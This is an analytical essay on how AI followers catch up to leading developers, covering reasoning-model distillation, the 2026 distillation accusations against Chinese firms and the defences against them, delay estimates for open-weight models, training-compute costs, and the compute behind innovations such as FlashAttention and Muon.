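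R1's 32-billion-parameter student closes more of the gap to its teacher in mathematics than in science. Muennighoff and colleagues list scores for both models and for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On AIME 2024, the student covers 45.9 of the 53.1 points between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1, or 86%. The share is 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA Diamond. These figures are rough because DeepSeek trained the student from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, not the Instruct version. Imitation may close less of the gap on GPQA Diamond because its science questions demand more factual knowledge.

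More examples do not seem to close the rest of the gap. Zhang and colleagues list two other projects that distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Light-R1 used about 76,000 examples in its main stage, and AM used 1.4 million. Both resulting models scored within half a point of DeepSeek's student. When the AM team used a larger, 72-billion-parameter student, the score rose to 76.5%.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 |
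|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| LIMO, 32B | Several models and human experts | 817 | 57.1% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 69.0% |
| Light-R1, 32B | R1 | 76,000, then about 3,000 | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek's student, 32B | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM, 32B | R1 | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| AM, 72B | R1 | 1.4 million | 76.5% |

The main limit on distillation seems to be the size of the student model rather than the supply of text from the teacher model. A small team can easily buy more text, but a larger student needs a larger base model.

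### Whether a student can pass its teacher

L_full is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so training a student to copy everything never rewards it for doing better than the teacher, even where the teacher is wrong. But a team can also choose what the student copies, or train it another way afterward.

If a team keeps only the teacher's correct answers, the remaining text reads like the work of a better problem-solver than the teacher. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one attempt at each problem, and 86.7% when its most common answer over many attempts is used. Given 64 attempts, it finds the right answer at least once for 90% of the problems. If R1 did as well on a set of training problems, a team with an answer key could collect correct solutions to nine in ten.

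This filtering has helped less in practice than one would expect. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, tried several ways of selecting the best half, and found none that clearly beat training on all of them. Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning, which it evidently did.

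Midway through making R1, DeepSeek took a model that had finished its first round of reinforcement learning, kept its better answers, and used them to train the next version. The new version scored 33.2% on LiveCodeBench's hard problems, against 30.4% for the model that had supplied the answers. On medium problems the two were level. This is weak evidence that a model can surpass the one whose answers it trained on, because the gap is about three points on one part of one test, and the new version also trained on other material, such as writing tasks.

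Reinforcement learning after distillation has a much larger effect, because the reward comes from an answer checker and does not depend on the teacher. Guha and colleagues tested AceReason and Skywork-OR1, which other teams had made by running reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. The two models scored 71.0% and 68.3% on AIME 2024, up from the student's 51.3%. Both still score below R1, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters.

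The clearest case of a student surpassing its teacher is Ant Group's trillion-parameter model, which gained about nine points on AIME 2026 after learning from its predecessor's answers and training further. But the predecessor was the same size and came from the same team, and none of the small students here surpassed a much larger teacher in general ability. To surpass a leader through distillation, a team would probably need a base model about as strong as the leader's and a large amount of its own reinforcement learning.

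### The accusations of 2026

Large companies distil too, and in 2026 American developers accused several Chinese ones of doing so without permission. OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to a memo reported by Taipei Times (2026). Reports of the memo give no count of exchanges, but later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures for its Claude models, and the company raised them twice during the year. Anthropic says the accused companies used fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions.

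| Anthropic's disclosure | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

The June figure covers April to June and comes from a letter to US senators, reported in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The September figure comes from Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), which puts the total for five campaigns at nearly 200 million exchanges. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

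The American government has gone further than the companies. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, and say that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek says that answers from OpenAI's models got into V3-Base's training data by accident.

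The accused companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, according to The News's version of the story. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state-run *Global Times* when it published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of research at the institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that the Chinese government had warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

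Other reasons for doubt are stronger than Tian's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends in significant part on American models, so people are wrong to see it as proof that controls on chip exports have failed. Anthropic supports those controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion. To test Anthropic's argument, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the two.

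The number of exchanges is a poor substitute for such a test. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are only a quarter of the 600,000 reasoning examples it drew from its own models for its distilled students, but s1 shows that 1,000 well-chosen answers can change a model's scores dramatically. Even 200 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would total 200 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base. Distillation on this scale could shape a model's later training, but it would not replace pretraining.

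None of the accused companies is a small team. If the accusations are true, even companies that can pretrain their own large models go to great trouble to get answers from a leader's model. That supports the view that followers would slow down without leaders, though it does not show by how much.

### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence against distillation is to hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Guha and colleagues trace the wave of distilled reasoning models to teacher models whose reasoning was visible, including Gemini, QwQ and R1. A student model trained only on final answers has much less to imitate. But hiding the reasoning also prevents users from checking how the model reached its answer.

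A developer can also alter its model's output so that it remains useful to readers but is less useful for training another model. Anthropic says it is developing such safeguards and intends them not to degrade the service for legitimate customers. It has also built software to detect suspicious patterns of use, shares its findings with other companies, and now applies stricter checks to education, security research and start-up accounts.

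Anthropic's announcement includes no measurement of how much these defences burden ordinary users. The stricter checks apply to students, researchers and young companies, most of whom have nothing to do with distillation. Detection software also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand accounts on a service with ten million honest customers, it would flag 10,000 of them. For comparison, Anthropic attributed about 24,000 accounts to the three campaigns it disclosed in February.

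These measures also don't prevent distillation from open-weight models such as QwQ-32B. A leader can still protect its newest abilities, which followers appear to want most. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

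## How far behind followers are, and what sets the delay

Even without distillation, followers would eventually reach what leaders have now, because training gets cheaper every year. For example, Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of such a drop comes from chips, which have delivered about twice as many operations per dollar every two years, and the rest comes from better algorithms.

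### Why leaders usually get there first

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access and performance effects with three developers: a large investor in computing, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can afford to train a model that performs well enough to have a certain capability. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor can afford one, then the company, and finally the individual. But the same efficiency gains also let the large investor train better models on its own budget, so by the time the individual has the capability, the investor has gained others.

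The example assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that nobody uses a model they did not train. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. The delay is longer because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, but open weights and paid access to models shorten it.

Followers also catch up when a task has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so leaders had almost nothing left to gain. General capability has no obvious ceiling, but individual benchmarks do, so a follower can look closer to the leaders than it is when the best models have nearly solved the benchmark used to compare them.

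### The delay in years

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without numbers, but a simple version of the model gives a delay in years. Let the leader have R times as much computing as the follower. Training efficiency improves g-fold a year for both, and both computing budgets grow k-fold a year. Capability depends on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses them. If the follower has effective compute C today, then after t years

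follower: C × (gk)^t

leader: R × C × (gk)^t

The follower reaches the leader's present level, R × C, after D years, when (gk)^D = R. Taking logarithms gives

D = ln R / ln(gk)

If R = 100 and budgets stay constant (k = 1), the delay is about 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.6 years at g = 6, and 1.1 years at g = 60.

The delay grows slowly with R. At g = 6, a follower with a thousandth of the leader's computing is only 1.3 years further behind than one with a hundredth. Secret methods have the same effect as extra computing. If the leader's secret methods are three times as efficient as the follower's methods, R triples, which adds about seven months at g = 6.

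The delay also depends on budgets. A team with a constant budget still gets about 1.4 times as many operations each year because chips improve, which cuts the delay at g = 6 from 2.6 years to about 2.2. The leaders' budgets are growing much faster. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

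If both sides' computing grew fourfold a year, the delay at R = 100 and g = 6 would be only 1.4 years. A small team can rarely manage that. If its computing stayed constant while the leader's grew fourfold, R would grow as well, and the delay would lengthen by about nine months every year. (Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving customers, so its training runs may be growing more slowly.)

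### How fast training gets cheaper

The three values of g come from different measurements. The lowest, 3, is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on language models and their predecessors going back to 2012. It covers only pretraining, so reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's would not count towards it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the figure at about 6. It combines frontier models' capability scores with estimates of their training compute, then works out statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. The figure includes gains from reinforcement learning because capability scores reflect every stage of training.

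The figure of 60 comes from measuring how quickly later models catch up. For each score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the analyst identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. A line fitted through those models shows how fast the required compute fell. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the weighted average across all scores is about 57-fold a year, and the median is about 16-fold. Results for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the average depends heavily on the weighting. The analyst's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

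A catch-up rate should be higher than a rate of pure algorithmic progress, because followers benefit from distillation and knowing which approach worked. It also includes gains that are not progress in training, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on problems like those in the benchmarks, and reasoning models score higher partly by using more compute on each answer. A value of 60 may therefore describe followers who have leaders to copy, but it is a poor guide to what a small team could do alone.

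*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for training, but it is only a rough cross-check, because the price of running a model also falls when chips improve or sellers compete harder.

These estimates all treat g as one number, but some gains depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the model's parameters. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small team that adopted it would gain much less than a leader, so the team's g would be lower and its delay longer than the formula gives.

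### Measured delays

Most measurements of the delay compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the delay at about three months.

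The formula predicts longer delays than these. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. At g = 6 and constant budgets, that difference should mean a delay of 16 months. But Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, passed GPT-5 after about eight. At g = 60 the formula gives seven months, which fits much better, as one would expect if Moonshot benefited from leaders' work as well as its own better algorithms.

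The comparison is rough because the uncertainty in each model's score is larger than the gap between them, and training compute can be a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of that compute.

These delays are also those of companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, not of small teams. At the speed assumed earlier, two thousand chips could do the training computation for Kimi K2.5 in about 12 weeks, but Moonshot also had to find a recipe that worked.

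In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This delay measures how soon the card's owner can use a capability, but someone else has to train the model first. Epoch AI also warned that the delay in real use may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

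Comparisons of public models leave out those that leaders have not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published in December, describes three unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model available to the public, scored 179.4. An internal model from September scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3. Anthropic was therefore more than two months ahead of its own public models, and followers were further behind Anthropic than a comparison of released models would suggest.

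### Benchmark scores and practical work

A model can match a leader's scores long before it can do the same work. R1 slightly exceeded o1's announced AIME score four months after OpenAI published it. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By August 2026, about a year and a half after R1, they judged that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that had produced Anthropic's revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, and this is an assessment of the market rather than a controlled test, but it shows that an exam score can be a poor measure of usefulness.

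Measured delays are also longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on the public ones. Public questions can leak into training data, as MATH-500's did, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. Open models were least far behind around the release of R1, so judging from that period alone would make followers seem to catch up faster than they usually do.

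Those figures measure how long users of open models had to wait for a given score, not how far behind the newest open model is. *How far behind are open models?* records a delay whenever an open model first passes a score that a closed model had already passed. A release after a long wait can pass several such scores at once, including one that a closed model passed much earlier. For example, Kimi K2.5 accounts for one delay of ten months, although the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

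Delays on specialised tests fall between these results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM 5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a delay of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

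| Measure | Published | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
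| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Models on one consumer chip | August 2025 | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |

A six-month delay in cybersecurity leaves little time to prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How much computing the frontier takes

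In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some of them had set new performance records, and Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress. He also said, according to 机器之心, that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it to run experiments and produce training data.

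Many outsiders had assumed that Anthropic used more computing. If a leader's runs are smaller than people thought, R is smaller too, and followers are closer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Its example is Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances while monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If less computing is enough, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter added that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

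Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the same forum, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov supposed that the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods have since become about three times as efficient, so matching it today would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. These are an outsider's guesses, but the objection doesn't depend on them, because Kaplan's statement sets no limit on what the largest Claude models used.

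The disagreement affects the delay less than it might seem. Tripling the leader's training run adds about seven months at g = 6, which is long compared with the measured delays but doesn't determine whether a small team could ever match that run.

Even a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs far more than most small teams can afford. With each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. As a check, GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ would have cost up to about $480 million in 2023, or $170 million after three years of improvement in chips. These figures are rough.

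| Hardware | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| One eight-chip server | About 1,000 years |
| 2,000 chips | About 4 years |
| 29,000 chips | About 100 days |

A team with 2,000 chips could instead spend five months on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At g = 6 and with constant budgets, a run of that size would match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 15 months. A team with one server, which manages 10²³ FLOP in a year, would need nearly four years. Both estimates assume the team gets every improvement in method as soon as the leader does.

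Comparing only final runs makes a small team look closer than it is, because a leader also uses computing to work out what should go into that run. The $140 million is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, though much of that spending went on serving customers. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing equivalent to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. If each had a third of 4 million, it would have had nearly 700 times as much computing as a team with 2,000 H100s. With R = 700 and g = 6, the delay is about 3.7 years rather than 15 months. The actual delay depends on how much of the leader's experimenting the team has to repeat.

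## What it takes to invent a better training method

A follower can use the results of a leader's experiments without repeating most of them, but a team with no leader to copy would have to run its own. Its prospects then depend on how much it costs to find a better method and to show that the method still works in a large model.

### What past inventions cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and both developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

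The experiments behind a new method can take very little compute in total. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Their experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a modern eight-chip server could repeat them all in three and a half hours. The last column below gives the time for other entries in the catalogue at the same speed.

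| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original paper | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of dividing text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting weights | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
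| Chinchilla scaling laws, on how to split computing between model size and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| DeepSeekMoE, a form of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 14 months |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Nearly 4 years |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible if a regulator had capped researchers' computing. A cap at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would a hardware cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

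Half of the 36 innovations in the catalogue each took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which an eight-chip server can do in under four days, and 29 took less than the server could do in a year. All the experiments together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base. A team with 2,000 chips could do that much computation in about three weeks.

"About half" is a generous count, though. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Many of these nine spread training across a large cluster, so their inventors needed a large cluster to test them. One used hardware equal to roughly 480 H100s. A cap on operations and a cap on hardware would therefore block different inventions, and only about a third of the 36 clearly fall under both a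 cap of 10²¹ FLOP and one of eight H100s. Hardware figures exist for only 23 of the innovations, and ten of the 13 without them used more than 10²² FLOP, so the hardware result probably makes small teams look more capable than they were.

The experiments are also getting bigger. Excluding innovations that needed negligible computing, the computation used to develop each one has grown 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the hardware used has grown 2.14-fold. Computing per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers are spending more. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That much computation would take two weeks on 2,000 chips and ten years on one server.

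Barnett's method also misses several costs:

- It leaves out failed experiments, because papers mostly report what worked. Guha and colleagues needed more than 1,000 experiments to settle on one set of training examples.
- It counts the first paper about a method, but often not the later and larger tests that persuaded a developer to use it.
- It leaves out the earlier research that each method built on.
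- It cannot include methods that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic invented and kept secret.

Other factors that Barnett left out might favour small teams. Barnett covered only pretraining, and experiments on later stages may need less computing power. Researchers with little computing power would also use it more carefully, stopping weak experiments sooner.

Experiments that take little compute aren't necessarily run by outsiders. Barnett attributes only seven of the 36 innovations to academia and the other 29 to industry. SwiGLU, a change to the network's design that took 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, has a single author, but he worked at Google. Part of the imbalance may come from developers preferring their own work, since DeepSeek invented five of the 17 innovations listed for V3. Still, someone inside a large company knows what its unpublished experiments found and can get a promising idea tested at scale.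 Outsiders usually have neither advantage, though small groups of them succeeded without it in developing FlashAttention and an optimizer called Muon.

### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on other tokens in the text. For a text of n tokens, the calculation fills a table of n × n scores, or 67 million for 8,192 tokens. A standard program writes the table to the chip's large, slow memory and then reads it back. Chips calculate much faster than they move data, so they are idle for much of this time. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and four other academics in the United States published in 2022, works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. It keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table.

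*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the method's speed-up over standard attention at two to four times. In the paper's tests, the method cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for a 50-million-parameter model and from 484 minutes to 320 for a 110-million-parameter model. Its compute-equivalent gain, measured in FLOP, is about 1 because it does the same calculation in less time. The catalogue therefore includes inventions that barely show up in FLOP-based estimates of progress.

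The FlashAttention experiments used hardware equal to about eight A100 chips. Verifying the method for large runs also took little compute. FlashAttention gives the same result as ordinary attention, so a developer could check it by comparing the two over a few training steps, without risking a large run. When Meta used FlashAttention in Llama 3, it tested the method at a far larger scale in a run it was going to pay for anyway.

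### Muon

Proving that a new optimizer works is much harder. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, and a different rule produces a different model. *Muon Optimizer Appreciation*, an essay by the researcher Jianlin Su, argues that most developers had made only small adjustments to the optimizer AdamW because of the "enormous validation costs" of major changes.

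AdamW sets the step for each weight separately, using that weight's recent history. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights. The accumulated change for a matrix, M, usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in many others, and Muon makes them nearly equal. In symbols, if M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the different directions, Muon uses UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and sets every strength to 1. Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon scales M down to get a matrix X and then repeats the following step five times:

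X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each round changes a strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Two directions that start with strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 finish at about 0.68 and 0.71. Neither is exactly 1, but they are now almost equal, and the weaker direction is no longer drowned out.

Seven people developed the training method Muon (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) in contests to train a small model to a fixed score as fast as possible. Muon cut the record for one image-recognition task from 3.3 seconds on an A100 chip to 2.6, and made the record for matching the smallest GPT-2 model 1.35 times faster. Jordan and colleagues also list a model that matched the largest GPT-2 for $175 of computing. These contests are a good test for a small team because rivals have already tuned the method the team has to beat. But they could not show whether Muon would work in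 a model hundreds of times larger.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI paid to find out. When Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tried the original version on larger models with more data, its advantage shrank. In a test with an 800-million-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, Muon learned faster at first, but some weights then grew too large. The team fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A second problem was that the typical size of Muon's changes depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns it is 1/√max(A, B), so the largest matrices changed too slowly. The corrected rule is

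W_new = W − η × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

where O is Muon's evened-out change, η the step size and λ the strength of the decay. The square root cancels the effect of shape, and the factor 0.2 makes the changes about as large as AdamW's, so developers can keep the settings they had already tuned for AdamW.

With both corrections, Liu and colleagues compared the optimizers on five model sizes from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. They then used Muon to train the 16-billion-parameter Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens, and trained an otherwise identical model with AdamW on the first 1.2 trillion. At that point, Moonlight was well ahead on a programming test (37.2% to 29.3%) and ahead on competition mathematics (19.8% to 16.1%). It was level on general knowledge and slightly behind on one set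 of reasoning tasks.

Moonlight's training took about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, counting the 2.2 billion parameters active for each token. At $2 per chip-hour, that is a little over $100,000, about 600 times the $175 run. A well-funded small team could afford this, and 2,000 chips could finish in just over a day. But Moonlight did not show that the same method would work unchanged for the largest models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Moonshot needed another fix for its much larger Kimi K2, a limit on the scores inside the attention calculation that prevents them from causing sudden jumps in the loss. By mid-2026, *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) listed Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with Muon.

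Other tests have found gains of different sizes. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) supports Moonshot's result, finding that Muon needs 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, found that Muon saved only 10–15% of tokens. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared Muon and similar methods with a carefully tuned AdamW and reported speed-ups of 30–40% in training steps. According to *Muon: A Scalable Matrix Orthogonalization Optimizer for LLM Training*, a reader's notes on the research, that advantage fell to about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. In *AdamW or Muon?*, a researcher gave both optimizers equal time on a 4.7-billion-parameter model and got nearly equal losses, 2.237 with Muon and 2.243 with AdamW.

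Part of the disagreement comes from what the tests hold equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but AdamW won on language when both had equal training time. The models were small, and Muon's extra calculations took more than half of the training time. In a large model, they add little time. When NVIDIA measured Kimi K2's training on 256 of its chips, switching to Muon reduced the speed of the model's own calculations by only 2%. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, on Dao's website, has since cut the time Muon itself takes by up to half in trillion-parameter models. So a small team that judged Muon by training time on small models could have rejected an optimizer that several leading Chinese developers now use.

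### Gains that depend on scale

Muon's overhead is one reason why a method can look worse in a small test than in a large run. A more general reason is that loss can fall faster with added computing under the new method than under the old one. Researchers usually find that loss falls as a power of the compute C, down to a floor that no model can get below. Suppose that the part above the floor falls as C⁻ᵃ under the old method and C⁻ᵇ under the new one, and that the two methods tie at compute C₀. If the new method uses C, the old one needs some larger amount C′ to do as well, where

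(C′/C₀)⁻ᵃ = (C/C₀)⁻ᵇ

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′/C = (C/C₀)^(b/a − 1)

If a = 0.05 and b = 0.06, the exponent is 0.2, so the gain is 6.3-fold at 10,000 times C₀ and 40-fold at 100 million times C₀. At a hundredth of C₀ the gain is 0.4, which means the new method is worse, since the old one would get the same result with 40% of the computing. If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale, so the two methods never cross.

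The same formula also describes gains that shrink. Liu and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW. If those values are exact, a twofold gain would shrink to 1.4-fold after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The exponents are too close, and the tested models too few, to support a firm prediction, but the difference is consistent with reports of Muon's advantage fading.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, used this idea to investigate which inventions produced the progress that Ho and colleagues had estimated at threefold a year, the figure given earlier. Over 2012 to 2023, that estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold improvement.

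They first replaced the modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, one at a time, with older ones. No modern component improved efficiency by as much as a factor of two. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network normalises its signals, and a newer way of encoding the order of tokens gave 1.44-fold. The gains also overlapped. When the team replaced four components together, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying the separate results would give 3.55. A team hoping to pass a leader by combining small improvements, such as five threefold gains, might therefore gain much less than the 243-fold that multiplying them would give.

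Next they compared whole designs at many sizes, testing the Transformer against the LSTM, the previous standard, which reads text one token at a time. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. Loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An early Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so updating those components did little to make the efficiency gains grow with scale.

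The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, advised developers with ten times the compute to use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the training tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform similarly at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but their results diverge in larger runs.

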